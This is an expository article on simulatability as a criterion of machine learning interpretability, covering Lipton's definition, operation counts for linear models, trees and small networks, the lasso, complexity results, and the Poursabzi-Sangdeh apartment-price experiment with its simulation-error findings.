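# Simulatability as a criterion of model interpretability, and how it has been tested on people

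## What simulatability means and how it can be tested

Simulatability is a criterion for calling a machine learning model interpretable. A model is simulatable if a person can take its inputs and parameters and work out its output, calculation by calculation, in reasonable time. Researchers have offered many accounts of what it means to understand a model. Simulatability is among the strictest, and also among the easiest to test, because it describes something a person either can or cannot do.

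A person can simulate a small model with pencil and paper. In *Manipulating and Measuring Model Interpretability*, Poursabzi-Sangdeh, Wortman Vaughan and colleagues (2018) built a model that predicts the sale price of apartments on New York's Upper West Side. It adds $350,000 for each bathroom and $1,000 for each square foot, then subtracts $260,000. For a 750-square-foot apartment with one bathroom, that is $350,000 plus $750,000 minus $260,000, or $840,000. Anyone who works out that figure has simulated the model, whether or not the prediction is accurate. This apartment sold for $849,000, close to the prediction. Another one-bathroom apartment, of 800 square feet, sold for only $649,000, but a person who answers $890,000 has still simulated the model perfectly, because that is the price the model predicts.

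Zachary Lipton (2016) described simulatability in *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a paper for the ICML Workshop on Human Interpretability in Machine Learning. In the strictest sense, he wrote, a model is transparent if a person can contemplate the whole of it at once. He then restated this to mean that a person can take the input data and the model's parameters and "in reasonable time step through every calculation required to produce a prediction". He did not define "reasonable" precisely, but he thought a thousand parameters were clearly too many.

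Some people have a practical need to simulate a model. Slack, Friedler and colleagues (2019), in *Assessing the Local Interpretability of Machine Learning Models*, give the example of a defense attorney who may want to verify a client's risk score, which requires redoing the model's calculation.

### Models, features and parameters

In this field, a model is a rule that turns an input into an output. According to the later magazine version of *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, a training algorithm takes a large collection of inputs paired with their known outputs and returns a model that can predict the output for a new input.

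The input consists of features, such as the number of bathrooms. The parameters are the numbers set during training, which in the apartment model are $350,000, $1,000 and the $260,000 deduction. Features vary between apartments, while the parameters stay fixed after training. Lipton's definition gives the person both. Someone who sees only the apartments and the predicted prices can perhaps guess at the rule but cannot step through it.

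The apartment model is a linear regression. Google's *Linear regression*, a page of teaching material, writes the general form as

y′ = b + w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

where each x is a feature, each w is the weight that multiplies it, and b is a constant, the bias or intercept. In a sparse linear model most of the weights are zero, so only a few features count.

A classification model predicts a class, such as "spam" or "not spam", rather than a number. Logistic regression is the classification model closest to the linear regression in the apartment example. It computes the same kind of weighted sum, z, and converts it to a number between 0 and 1 with the formula 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). If the result exceeds a threshold, often 0.5, the output is "yes", and otherwise "no". For example, with inputs of 2, −1 and 3 and weights of −1.3, 0.6 and 0.4, the products are −2.6, −0.6 and 1.2, and their sum is −2.0. The formula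 converts that to about 0.12, so the output is "no".

Those figures come from Google's *Machine Learning Glossary*, where they illustrate a single neuron of a neural network. Like logistic regression, a neuron adds up weighted inputs and applies a fixed function to the total. A neural network arranges many neurons in layers and feeds the results of one layer into the next. A deep network has more than one layer between input and output. No single step is harder than in logistic regression, but there are many more steps, and a mistake in an early layer carries through to the end.

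A decision tree is a branching series of tests on the features. To simulate the tree, a person starts at the top, or root, checks a condition such as whether a patient's diastolic blood pressure is over 150, takes the matching branch, and repeats this until reaching an endpoint, or leaf, which holds the output.

### Three levels of transparency

Lipton used "transparency" to mean an understanding of how a model works, and he distinguished three levels of it. Simulatability is transparency at the level of the entire model.

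Decomposability requires each part of a model (each input, parameter and calculation) to have an intuitive explanation. For example, a weight in a linear model can represent the strength of the association between a feature and the outcome. Models with anonymous or heavily engineered features don't meet this criterion, even if they have few features. Lipton also warned against trusting the intuitive reading of a weight. The association between vaccination and flu risk can be positive or negative depending on whether the model also has features for old age, infancy and immune deficiency.

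Algorithmic transparency concerns the training procedure. For linear models, one can prove that training will settle on a unique solution, even on unseen data. Lipton knew of no such guarantee for deep networks.

The relationship between these levels is not fully settled. The survey *Explainable Artificial Intelligence (XAI)* (2019) treats them as nested, so that a simulatable model is also decomposable and algorithmically transparent, but this does not follow from Lipton's definitions. A person can easily compute a weighted sum of three features labeled only *a*, *b* and *c* by hand without knowing what any part of it means. A neural network with a handful of neurons might also be small enough to step through, even though its training came with no guarantee. A person can therefore simulate a model without understanding it in other ways, which affects how much a successful simulation test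 can establish.

All three levels differ from post-hoc explanation, which is information about a model's output that is produced after training and need not show how the model computes. For example, a saliency map highlights the regions of an image that would most affect the output if they changed. Another method supports a diagnosis by pointing to similar past cases. Lipton observed that people are interpretable only in this way, because they can give reasons for a decision but nobody can step through the workings of their brains. Post-hoc explanation has the advantage of working on models of any size without reducing their accuracy, but an explanation can be plausible and wrong. Lipton compared this to college admissions, where talk of "leadership" has sometimes disguised racial discrimination. A person who computes the output from the model's parameters avoids this risk, because there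 is no separate explanation that could differ from the model.

### The habit Lipton was arguing against

Lipton drew these distinctions because researchers kept calling linear models interpretable, and deep networks uninterpretable, without saying in what sense. Molnar, for example, writes in the textbook chapter *Linear Regression* that a linear model is easy to interpret because the relationship it learns is linear. In Lipton's view, such a claim is incomplete until the writer says which kind of interpretability is meant.

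Lipton argued that whether linear models are more interpretable than deep networks depends on the sense of interpretability. Linear models are more algorithmically transparent, but they are more simulatable only when they are small, and a large one may be as opaque as a deep network. Deep networks can even be more decomposable, because they tend to use raw or lightly processed features that mean something to a reader, whereas a linear model often needs elaborate hand-built features to perform as well. Lipton also gave deep networks a clear advantage for some kinds of post-hoc explanation, because the representations they learn are well suited to pictures and verbal descriptions.

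He returned to the complaint in *The Doctor Just Won't Accept That!* (2017). He noted that some papers defined interpretability as simplicity, others required every parameter to have an intuitive meaning, and others required outputs that only rise or only fall as an input grows. Many gave no definition. He proposed that anyone who claims a model is interpretable should fix a definition and show that the model satisfies it.

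### From a definition to a task for people

Lipton estimated what a person could step through, but he ran no experiments to test his estimate. In *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*, Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) proposed ways to get evidence. They complained that researchers would declare a class of models interpretable, such as sparse linear models or rule lists, and then optimize within that class, relying on a notion of "you'll know it when you see it". Nobody could say whether all the models in the class were equally interpretable, or how to compare a model with few features to one with few prototypes (typical examples to which the model compares each new input).

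They sorted evaluations into three grades:

- Application-grounded evaluation uses real people on the real task. If a model is meant to help doctors diagnose a disease, doctors diagnose with it, and the researcher checks whether they do better. An important comparison is how much an explanation written by another person would have helped.
- Human-grounded evaluation uses real people on a simplified task that keeps the essence of the real one. Laypeople can take part, so the experiment costs less and can be larger.
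- Functionally-grounded evaluation uses no people. The researcher measures a formal property that stands in for interpretability, such as the number of nonzero weights or the depth of a tree.

The last grade is the cheapest and depends on the other two. Doshi-Velez and Kim thought it most appropriate for kinds of model that experiments on people had already validated. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* (2026), which compares models using Lipton's three levels, uses limits on model structure as a proxy for simulatability, on the grounds that tracing a decision path takes mental effort. This proxy is reasonable only if people compute the output of smaller models more reliably, and only an experiment can show whether they do.

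Two of the human-grounded tasks that Doshi-Velez and Kim described bear directly on simulatability. In forward simulation, a person receives an explanation and an input and must say what the model will output, whether or not that output is true. The $840,000 sum is an example. In counterfactual simulation, the person also knows the model's output for that input and is asked about a change. In the original version, the person had to say what must change for the model to give some other, desired output. For example, a participant who knows that the model's output is $840,000 might have to find a way to reach $1,190,000, and could answer with a second bathroom or another 350 square feet.

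Most later experimenters reversed the question, showing people an edited input and asking them to predict the new output. *Evaluating Explainable AI* (Hase and Bansal, 2020) did this because it was easier to run at scale than collecting participants' own edits. Slack and colleagues used the same form and called it "what if" local explainability. It matches the other half of the attorney's job, arguing how far the score would move if some fact about the client were slightly different. The reversed task can be much easier than forward simulation. A participant who is told that the apartment has gained a bathroom needs only one weight and one addition, and can ignore the rest of the model.

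Doshi-Velez and Kim allowed the "explanation" in these tasks to be either the model itself or a post-hoc account of it, and the meaning of the word "simulatability" began to change from there. Hase and Bansal call a model simulatable when a person can predict its behavior on new inputs, and they don't mention parameters. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (2026) defines simulatability as the degree to which someone can correctly predict a model's outputs when given its explanations. This is a different property from Lipton's. A person could predict a vast network's outputs well from a good summary of its behavior without doing any of its calculations, and under the newer usage that network would count as simulatable.

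### What a simulation test measures

Neither Lipton nor Doshi-Velez and Kim specified a scoring procedure, and *Learning a Formula of Interpretability to Learn Interpretable Formulas* (2020) notes that no specific protocol exists. For a classification model or a multiple-choice question, the natural score is accuracy, the share of answers that match the model's. For a model that outputs a number, an exact match is too much to expect, and Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead used simulation error, defined as |*m* − *u*|, where *m* is the model's prediction and *u* is the person's guess at that prediction. A participant who guesses $900,000 when the model predicts $840,000 has a simulation error of $60,000, regardless of the actual sale price.

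The remaining measure is time, which Lipton's wording makes part of the criterion. A participant who gets the right answer after an hour of arithmetic has shown only that the calculation is possible. Slack and colleagues therefore recorded how long people took as well as whether they were right.

None of these numbers means much alone, because people can score well by guessing, without understanding the model. If a model outputs "no" for nine inputs in ten, a participant who always answers "no" is right 90 percent of the time. Slack and colleagues chose their test items to prevent this. The model's output was "yes" for half of the original inputs and half of the altered ones, and the alteration changed the output in half of the pairs. Random answers would then score 50 percent, as would always answering that the alteration made no difference.

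Participants can also predict a model's output from their knowledge of the subject. Someone who knows New York apartment prices will often come close to a decent price model's prediction just by estimating the price. To prevent this, Slack and colleagues trained their models on invented data with features named by letters, so participants had no prior knowledge to use. This isolates the ability to follow the model's arithmetic well, but they acknowledge that it leaves open how people would do in a field they know. Hase and Bansal kept real subjects, movie reviews and personal income, but chose inputs for their forward test so that the model was wrong on half of them. A participant who always gave the true answer would therefore match the model only half the time.

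Even with careful selection, people can predict some of a model's outputs without an explanation. Hase and Bansal had participants predict the model's outputs once without explanations and again, on the same items, with them. Without explanations, participants were right about 63 percent of the time on the reviews and 71 percent on the income records, well above chance. If the experiment had included only the second round, all of that accuracy would have seemed to come from the explanations. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues instead compared participants who saw the model's weights (a clear model) with others who had to predict the same model's outputs with its weights hidden (a black-box model). Another group had no model and only estimated sale prices, so its results can show whether having a model helps people judge prices but cannot serve as a baseline for simulation error.

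## Why the criterion makes interpretability depend on model size

Simulatability depends on model size because Lipton's definition contains a time limit. People calculate at a limited speed, so a limit on time also limits the number of calculations they can do. A model of any type, whether a linear model, a decision tree or a neural network, can therefore meet the criterion if it needs few calculations and fails if it needs too many.

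### From a time limit to a limit on steps

There is good evidence that human working speed has a limit. In *The Unbearable Slowness of Being*, Zheng and Meister (2024) reviewed almost a century of measurements and estimated a person's information throughput at about 10 bits per second, where one bit is the answer to a well-chosen yes-or-no question. An expert typist, for example, produces about 10 characters per second, and English is so predictable that each character carries only about 1 bit. A champion at memorizing binary digits took in 1,467 of them in five minutes, or about 5 bits per second. The highest figures in the review, for reading and recognizing objects, are between 28 and 50 bits per second.

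*Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?* (2026) cites Sauerbrei and Pruszynski's objection to the figure of 10. In their view, the limit appears to hold for deliberate thought but not for the unconscious control of movement. Stepping through a model is deliberate thought, so the objection does not undermine the premise.

These rates rule out some models even before a person does any arithmetic. A random decimal digit carries about 3.3 bits, so a four-digit weight carries about 13. At 10 bits per second, a person would need 3.7 hours just to read 10,000 such weights. Even at 50 bits per second, it would take 44 minutes.

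The arithmetic takes longer than the reading. A model's operation count is the number of arithmetic and logical steps it performs on one input. A linear model with *k* non-zero weights needs *k* multiplications and *k* additions (including the one for the intercept), or 2*k* operations. The apartment model has two weights, so it needs four operations. If each operation takes five seconds, a plausible guess for someone with a calculator, the arithmetic takes 20 seconds.

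Counting a neural network's operations takes longer but is no harder. In a network with five inputs and three hidden units (neurons between the input and the output), each hidden unit performs five multiplications and five additions. It then compares the total with zero, because a common choice of fixed function replaces negative totals with zero. That makes 11 operations per unit and 33 for all three. The output neuron adds three multiplications, three additions and a comparison with the threshold, for a total of 40.

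| Model | Operations | Time at five seconds each |
|---|---|---|
| Linear, 3 non-zero weights | 6 | 30 seconds |
| Network, 5 inputs and 3 hidden units | 40 | 3 minutes 20 seconds |
| Linear, 1,000 non-zero weights | 2,000 | 2 hours 47 minutes |
| Linear, 10,000 non-zero weights | 20,000 | about 28 hours |

By this count, any linear model with more than 20 non-zero weights takes longer to simulate than the small network. The count grows quickly for networks, though, because every hidden unit has its own weight for every input. With 100 inputs and 100 hidden units, it is about 20,300, roughly the same as for the linear model with 10,000 weights. Networks in practical use therefore nearly always fail the criterion because of the number of steps they require.

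The ranking doesn't depend on the guess of five seconds per step. At half a second per step, the largest model in the table would still take almost three hours, while the smallest would take five minutes even at 50 seconds per step. Differences in difficulty between steps matter more, since comparing two numbers is quicker than multiplying them. Slack and colleagues, who tested operation counts on people, tallied arithmetic and logical steps separately.

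Long calculations also go wrong more often. If a person makes a mistake on one step in a hundred, and mistakes are independent, the chance of finishing without a mistake is 94 percent for 6 steps and 67 percent for 40. For 20,000 steps it is effectively zero, so even someone with unlimited patience would need to check the work.

### How the lasso shrinks a linear model

Lipton connected his definition to the common claim that sparse linear models are more interpretable than dense ones trained on the same inputs. Since both are linear, they differ only in size. He named the lasso as the method that produces sparse models. Tibshirani introduced the lasso in *Regression Shrinkage and Selection via the Lasso* (1996), partly because analysts with many features often want to find the few with the strongest effects.

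Ordinary linear regression chooses the weights that minimize the sum of squared errors on the training data, and this almost always leaves every feature with some non-zero weight. The lasso minimizes the same sum but puts a cap on the total size of the weights:

minimize Σᵢ (yᵢ − b − Σⱼ wⱼxᵢⱼ)²  subject to  Σⱼ |wⱼ| ≤ t

Here *i* indexes the training examples and *j* the features, yᵢ is the true outcome, and *t* is the cap. The analyst first puts all features on a common scale so that the cap applies to them alike. An equivalent version replaces the cap with a penalty, λ Σⱼ |wⱼ|, added to the squared errors. A larger λ has the same effect as a smaller *t*.

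The penalty grows by the same amount for each unit of weight, however small the weight already is. If giving a feature any weight would reduce the error by less than it adds to the penalty, the best weight for that feature is exactly zero. When the features are uncorrelated, the lasso moves every ordinary weight toward zero by the same fixed amount and stops at zero. Weights of 5, 2, −0.8 and 0.3, moved by 1, become 4, 1, 0 and 0. Ridge regression, an older method, penalizes the squares of the weights, so a tiny weight adds almost nothing to the penalty and there is no reason to remove it. With uncorrelated features, ridge regression multiplies every weight by the same factor. Halving the four weights gives 2.5, 1, −0.4 and 0.15, so a person still has four multiplications to do.

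Tibshirani also gave a geometric explanation that covers correlated features. With two weights, the cap allows the combinations within a square whose corners lie on the axes. Combinations with equal error form ellipses around the ordinary solution. The lasso solution is where a growing ellipse first touches the square, sometimes at a corner, where one weight is zero. For ridge regression, the allowed region is a circle, which has no corners.

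He tried the lasso on data from men about to have their prostates removed. The model predicted the logarithm of each man's prostate-specific antigen level from eight clinical measures. He set the cap to minimize an estimate of the error on new data, and the lasso kept three of the eight measures: cancer volume, prostate weight and whether the cancer had invaded the seminal vesicles. Not counting the logarithms of the first two measures, the number of operations fell from 16 to 6.

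A smaller model need not predict less accurately. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* compares ordinary linear regression with the lasso on 137 regression datasets and finds no significant difference in predictive performance, though the lasso models have fewer non-zero weights. The lasso makes a model smaller than it would otherwise be, but the result can still be large. When the same researchers added powers and products of features before applying the lasso, the resulting models had many more terms than plain linear regression. A lasso model that starts with 100,000 features and keeps 1% of them still has 1,000 weights, and working out a prediction by hand at five seconds a step takes almost three hours.

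### Total size and inference path

In a linear model, the number of steps needed to make a prediction rises with the number of weights. Lipton noted that a decision tree can behave differently, because the number of nodes may grow much faster than the length of the path from root to leaf. He suggested that simulatability might therefore have two subtypes, one based on the total size of the model and the other on the computation needed for one input.

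A balanced binary tree of depth 10 shows how far apart they can be. The root holds one test, the next level two, the next four, and so on down to 512, for a total of 2¹⁰ − 1, or 1,023 tests. A single input passes through only 10 of them, one per level. At five seconds a test, a person can follow the inference path in 50 seconds, but reading the whole tree takes 85 minutes. At depth 20, the path takes 100 seconds and the whole tree about two months without a break. (Slack and colleagues count 32 operations for a path of depth 10, because they include looking up each feature and checking whether the path has reached a leaf.)

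The distinction applies to some linear models too. A spam filter might store a weight for each of 10,000 words, but if an email contains only 50 of them, the other 9,950 features are zero and drop out of the sum. The person does 100 operations instead of 20,000, plus the work of finding 50 words in a long list. With an ordered list of rules, where the first rule that matches decides the output, the person may have to check only one rule or the entire list.

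Lipton's definition contains both subtypes, since contemplating the whole model at once concerns its total size and stepping through the calculations for a prediction concerns the inference path. Which one matters depends on the person's purpose. A defense attorney checking one client's risk score needs only the path for that client. An official confirming that a model never uses a prohibited feature must check every branch, including those that no client has yet reached. *Towards the Formalization of a Trustworthy AI for Mining Interpretable Models* (2025) makes the same division between local complexity, which depends on the number of conditions in the active rule or path, and global complexity, which depends on the number of rules, their average length and the branching of the whole structure.

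### No type of model passes by nature

Lipton extended his point about large linear models to rule-based systems and decision trees, and concluded that none of the three is intrinsically interpretable. An unwieldy list of rules or a deep tree could be less transparent than a compact neural network. *Principles and Practice of Explainable Machine Learning*, a 2021 review, likewise says that a very large number of rules would stop a person from working out the decision, even if each rule were simple. It adds that a neural network with no hidden layers might meet the criterion. Such a network is a single layer of weighted sums, and with one output it does the same calculation as a logistic regression, so the criterion should treat the two alike.

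The obvious weakness in this position is that "reasonable" is subjective. Lipton admitted this, but he thought the limits of human cognition confine the disagreement to several orders of magnitude. The arithmetic supports him. At five seconds a step, a person can do 12 steps in a minute and 28,800 in a forty-hour week, which differ by a factor of 2,400, or a little over three orders of magnitude. People with these two limits will disagree about the model with 1,000 weights, which takes about three hours. An attorney contesting a prison sentence might accept that, while a doctor with a patient in the room could not. But both will pass the model with three weights and fail a network with a billion weights, which would take more than 300 years if each weight needed one multiplication and one addition.

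### Is size a poor measure of comprehensibility?

Alex Freitas (2014), in *Comprehensible Classification Models*, objected to using model size as the only measure of how comprehensible a model is. Some examples support his objection. If two trees are the same size but one has anonymous codes for features, a doctor will learn less from that one. A very small model may also leave out factors that a specialist considers essential, and the specialist may then find it harder to understand than a larger one.

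This is a good argument against treating size as a measure of comprehension in general. It is a weaker argument against simulatability, because a person can work out a model's output without understanding what the calculation means.

A model's size can also be a poor guide to how hard it is to simulate, if the researcher counts the wrong units. *Learning Auditable Classifier Models* (2026) examines three methods (RuleFit, FIGS and SIRUS) that make a prediction by adding up the contributions of many rules. A person can easily read any one rule, but to reconstruct a prediction they must combine all the rules that apply to the input, and the number of those rules varies. Two rules about the same features may push the prediction in opposite directions, so neither alone gives the model's conclusion. Others use the same features with nested thresholds, and their contributions add up without a clear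 boundary. Two models with 30 rules each could therefore take very different amounts of work to simulate. The number of operations needed for a particular input captures much of this difference.

### Does the criterion exclude models that outperform people?

Lipton also worried that some arguments against black-box models seem to rule out any model that could match or surpass people on complex tasks. He wrote that insisting on transparency might win doctors' trust in the short term but hold back long-term improvements in health care.

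A person who could step through a chess program's calculations in reasonable time could play as well as the program. Nobody can play as well as the best programs, so nobody can simulate them. The same reasoning seems to rule out simulating any model that beats people at a task.

The argument has a gap, because it assumes that the model's advantage comes from how much it calculates for each input. A training procedure might discover a simple rule that nobody knew. People could then apply the rule by hand, and the model would be both simulatable and better than any person had been without it. Simulatability limits only the work of using a model, not the work of finding it. The prostate model is a modest example, since a computer searched for the weights but using them takes six operations.

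The strength of this reply depends on whether hard tasks have short rules, which probably varies by task. In chess, much of a program's strength comes from examining far more positions than a person can. An accurate decision tree for recognizing objects in photographs would probably be enormous. On tasks like these, the criterion does exclude the strongest models. Dropping the time limit, so that a person need only know how to carry out each step and be able to finish eventually, would admit these models but also every other model, because a person with unlimited time and paper can carry out any computer program.

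Excluding large models is a drawback of demanding simulatability, but it doesn't show that the definition is wrong. Lipton advised making sure, before giving up predictive power, that the desire for transparency is justified and isn't merely an institutional bias against new methods.

### What complexity theory adds

Operation counts treat all types of model alike. Other work finds differences between types by asking harder questions than what a model outputs for one input. *Model Interpretability through the Lens of Computational Complexity* (Barceló, Monet and colleagues, 2020) measures how hard it is for a computer to answer questions about models whose features and outputs are all yes or no.

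Suppose a model with four yes-or-no features, a, b, c and d, computes 4a + 3b + c − 2d and outputs "yes" if the total is at least 3. For an applicant with a, b and c but not d, the total is 8 and the output is "yes".

- What is the smallest change that would reverse the output? Removing a leaves a total of 4, which is still a "yes". Removing both a and b leaves 1, so the answer is two changes.
- What is the smallest set of the applicant's features that guarantees the output, whatever the other features are? Having a and b is enough, because in the worst case the total is 5. No single feature is enough.
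- If only some features are fixed, how many of the possible inputs get a "yes"? With a present and the rest unknown, seven of the eight possible inputs do.

For a linear model, the first two questions can be answered quickly by ranking the features by how much each one supports the current output, then working down from the top. For a neural network no such ranking exists, because the effect of one feature can depend on the others. Barceló and colleagues found the following results for three types of model, where "tractable" means that the computing time grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. The other labels mark problems for which researchers know no tractable method and mostly believe none exists.

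| Question | Decision trees | Linear classifiers | Neural networks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest change that reverses the output | Tractable | Tractable | NP-complete |
| Smallest set of features that guarantees the output | NP-complete | Tractable | Σ₂ᵖ-complete (believed harder than NP) |
| Whether a given set guarantees the output | Tractable | Tractable | coNP-complete |
| Number of inputs that get a "yes" | Tractable | #P-complete | #P-complete |

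Every question is easier to answer for trees than for networks. All but the counting question are also easier for linear classifiers than for networks, and a computer can efficiently approximate the count for a linear classifier but not for a network. Some questions are easier for trees than for linear classifiers, and others are harder. Barceló and colleagues also compared networks of different depths and found that, under a further standard assumption and with a limit on the number of digits in each weight, finding the smallest change is harder for networks with 36 layers than for networks with 6.

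These results give some support to the popular belief, criticized by Lipton, that linear models are more interpretable than neural networks. They don't contradict his argument about simulatability, because running a model on one input is tractable for all three types. The difference appears when a question covers many possible inputs. The original form of counterfactual simulation, finding a change that produces a desired output, is close to the question of the smallest change, so the type of model could matter a great deal. The reversed form that most experimenters used requires at most one more run of the model.

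Complexity theory describes how difficulty grows in the worst case, though, which can be a poor guide to what a person can do with a particular model. A network with five yes-or-no inputs has only 32 possible input combinations. If it has three hidden units, a person could work through all of them in 1,280 operations, or under two hours, and then answer every question in the table. With 30 inputs, there are over a billion combinations. Conversely, finding the smallest change in a linear model with 10,000 weights is tractable for a computer but infeasible by hand. Barceló and colleagues didn't claim to have the right definition of interpretability, and they noted that their comparisons depend on the choice of questions. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (2025) and *Additive Models Explained* (2025) have since applied the approach to other types of model.

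### Size limits in work from 2025 and 2026

Researchers who build models still rely on size when they call a model simulatable. Two recent papers limit decision trees to a depth of six, but they justify the limit by different subtypes of simulatability. *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* (2025) justifies it by the inference path, because a user examines at most one node per level and the depth therefore bounds the length of an explanation. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* justifies it by total size, because deeper trees would typically have hundreds or thousands of nodes. A tree of depth six has at most 63 tests. At five seconds per test, a person could follow one path in 30 seconds and read the whole tree in about five minutes, so the limit is sensible for either reason. The choice of six is still a convention, and a depth of five or eight would be about as easy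 to defend.

A limit on depth or nodes is also a poor measure of the work inside each node. An ordinary node might test whether a person is over 60. The trees in *Empowering Decision Trees via Shape Function Branching* use a more flexible function at each node, which could, for instance, send everyone under 20 or over 60 down one branch and everyone else down the other. *Literati* (2026), a later paper on the same kind of tree, argues that these nodes replace repeated splits and so make the tree more compact, which gives a person a feasible chance of reconstructing its predictions. But the person in this example still has to compare the age with two thresholds, so the tree has fewer nodes partly because one node combines two steps. A chart of the function may make those steps quicker, but that would need to be tested in experiments.

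Smaller trees can also take longer to train. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope* includes a method that searches for the best sparse tree. It produced much smaller trees than the standard method, with comparable accuracy, but took about a hundred times as long to train them.

Other work reverts to justifying models by type. *Interpretable DNA Sequence Classification via Dynamic Feature Generation in Decision Trees* (2026) adopts Lipton's criterion almost word for word, with a biologist doing the calculation, but then presents decision trees as interpretable by construction because their paths are explicit rules. By Lipton's argument, this holds only if the paths are short and each test is quick, and searching a DNA sequence for a pattern can take a person much longer than comparing two numbers. *Interpretable ML Under the Microscope*, despite its limit on depth, also assigns each method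 one main kind of transparency: simulatability for decision trees and decomposability for linear models, including the lasso. Yet a lasso model with three non-zero weights takes six operations, as many as there are tests on the longest path through a tree of depth six.

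## Apartment prices: predicting a two-feature and an eight-feature linear model

At five seconds a step, the two-feature apartment model takes 20 seconds to simulate and an eight-feature model takes 80, so a person with a calculator should be able to simulate either. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues tested whether people actually do so in a series of experiments, first posted in 2018 and published in revised form in 2021. Their first experiment, with 1,250 participants, is the central test of whether people simulate a sparse linear model more accurately than a larger one.

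### The design of the experiment

The participants were American workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks, and each received a flat $2.50. They looked at apartments on New York's Upper West Side, nearly all of which were real and had sold between 2013 and 2015. Each apartment had eight features: square footage, maintenance fee, number of bedrooms, number of bathrooms, total number of rooms, days on the market, distance from the subway, and distance from a school.

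The researchers randomly assigned participants to five groups. Four groups, of about 250 people each, were given a linear model that predicted the sale price. The model used either two features (bathrooms and square footage, the two most predictive) or all eight, and its weights were either visible (clear) or hidden (black-box). The fifth group had no model to simulate.

All participants saw all eight features of every apartment, even when the model used only two. The black-box groups also knew how many features their model used, because they answered a multiple-choice question about it before the experiment.

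For each of ten apartments in the training phase, participants saw the model's prediction, guessed the sale price, and then learned the true price. For each of twelve new apartments in the test phase, they guessed what the model would predict (forward simulation), saw its actual prediction, and then estimated the sale price themselves. These price estimates address a separate question, whether a model helps people judge prices. The simulation results cover only the first ten test apartments, because the researchers had picked the last two for their odd layouts.

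People could learn something about a model from the training phase even when its weights were hidden. Two of the training apartments had one bedroom, one bathroom and three rooms, but one had 750 square feet and a predicted price of $800,000, while the other had 550 square feet and a predicted price of $600,000. Anyone who compared them could work out that the model adds about $1,000 per square foot, which is the correct weight. The black-box groups are therefore a fairly demanding comparison, since they had examples to learn from and differed from the clear groups only in not seeing the weights.

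### Why the researchers varied only the presentation

A two-feature model and an eight-feature model would normally predict different prices for many apartments. If people guessed one model's predictions more accurately, this might be because those predictions were closer to what people expect apartments to cost, rather than because of the model's number of features.

The researchers avoided this problem by making the two models as similar as they could. They fitted the two-feature model first, then kept its two weights and its $260,000 deduction fixed while fitting weights for the other six features. Each model explained 82 percent of the variance in prices. They displayed every prediction to the nearest $100,000, and for the training phase and the first ten test items they used only apartments on which the two rounded predictions agreed.

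Everyone with a model therefore saw the same apartments and the same predictions. Because participants were randomly assigned to groups, any difference in simulation error beyond chance must come from how the researchers presented the model. The disadvantage of this design is that the eight-feature model was somewhat artificial. An ordinary eight-feature regression would have weighted bathrooms and square footage differently, and its predictions would have differed more from those of the two-feature model.

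### Working out both predictions

One of the test apartments had one bathroom and 925 square feet. The two-feature model's prediction is

350,000 × 1 + 1,000 × 925 − 260,000 = 1,015,000 dollars,

which participants saw as $1.0 million.

For the eight-feature model, a person has to do the same calculation and then add six more terms. Readers can work out the six extra weights from the tables of features and predictions in Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues' appendix.

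| Feature | Value | Weight | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bathrooms | 1 | 350,000 | 350,000 |
| Square feet | 925 | 1,000 | 925,000 |
| Bedrooms | 1 | 90,000 | 90,000 |
| Total rooms | 3 | −25,000 | −75,000 |
| Days on the market | 80 | −200 | −16,000 |
| Maintenance fee | 954 | −110 | −104,940 |
| Miles from the subway | 0.173 | 100,000 | 17,300 |
| Miles from a school | 0.312 | 100,000 | 31,200 |
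| Fixed deduction | | | −260,000 |
| **Prediction** | | | **957,560** |

The added steps are also harder. Multiplying 925 by 1,000 is easy, but few people can multiply 954 by 110 in their heads as quickly.

The extra work doesn't change the answer on the screen. The six added terms lower the prediction by $57,440, but both figures round to $1.0 million. The researchers chose all ten typical test apartments so that the two models' rounded predictions would match. A participant who had the eight weights could therefore have ignored six of them and still reached the right rounded answer for each of these apartments. Participants had no way of knowing this, but the clear eight-feature group had all the numbers that the clear two-feature group needed.

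### Simulation error in the four groups

The researchers had registered the prediction that people would simulate the clear two-feature model best, meaning that they recorded it publicly before collecting data. The results confirmed it. These are the average simulation errors that Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues reported:

| | Weights visible | Weights hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Two features | $132,000 | $206,000 |
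| Eight features | $261,000 | $239,000 |

The clear two-feature group had a lower error than the other three groups combined (t(994) = −12.06). The difference was about twelve times its standard error, the amount such a difference would typically vary by chance.

Showing people the weights reduced their average error by $74,000 with two features but increased it by $22,000 with eight. This interaction between seeing the weights and the number of features is far larger than chance would produce (F = 41.48 in the preprint by Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues). It is probably the most useful result for simulatability, because it is evidence that transparency doesn't make every linear model easier to simulate.

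The number of features mattered a little even when participants could not see the weights. In the black-box conditions, the error was $206,000 for two features and $239,000 for eight, although the apartments and predictions were identical. A likely reason is that people who believe a model uses only two features can ignore the rest when they compare a new apartment with earlier ones.

### How good is an error of $132,000?

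The ten displayed predictions ran from $600,000 to $2.0 million. Someone who answered $1.2 million every time would have had an average error of $390,000, and all four groups did much better than that. Someone who guessed each apartment's actual sale price would have missed the model's prediction by about $180,000 on average. Only the clear two-feature group did better. Even knowing every sale price would not explain its result, so at least some of its members were probably using the weights.

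On the other hand, the calculation has four steps, and a person who did them correctly would have had almost no error. Rounding doesn't explain the gap. Someone who calculated every two-feature prediction exactly but forgot to round would have been off by about $27,000 on average. The actual average error was almost five times that, or about 11 percent of a typical apartment's price.

Slips could explain part of this. A person who forgets the $260,000 deduction for the 925-square-foot apartment answers $1,275,000, which is $275,000 too high. But some people probably never did the calculation. If everyone in the group had either computed the prediction exactly or done no better than the two-feature black-box group, an average of $132,000 would mean that only about a third had computed it. The group surely didn't divide that neatly. Poursabzi-Sangdeh and colleagues have released their data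 and code, so other researchers could check how people's errors were distributed.

The payment may also have affected the results, because participants received the same amount however accurate they were. At five seconds a step, simulating the model for all twelve test apartments takes four minutes with two features and 16 minutes with eight. Many people will do four minutes of arithmetic for a task like this, but fewer will do 16. The experiment therefore measured what people did with the weights in front of them and little reason to be exact, whereas Lipton's criterion concerns what people are able to do. With a bonus for accuracy, the eight-feature group might have done much better.

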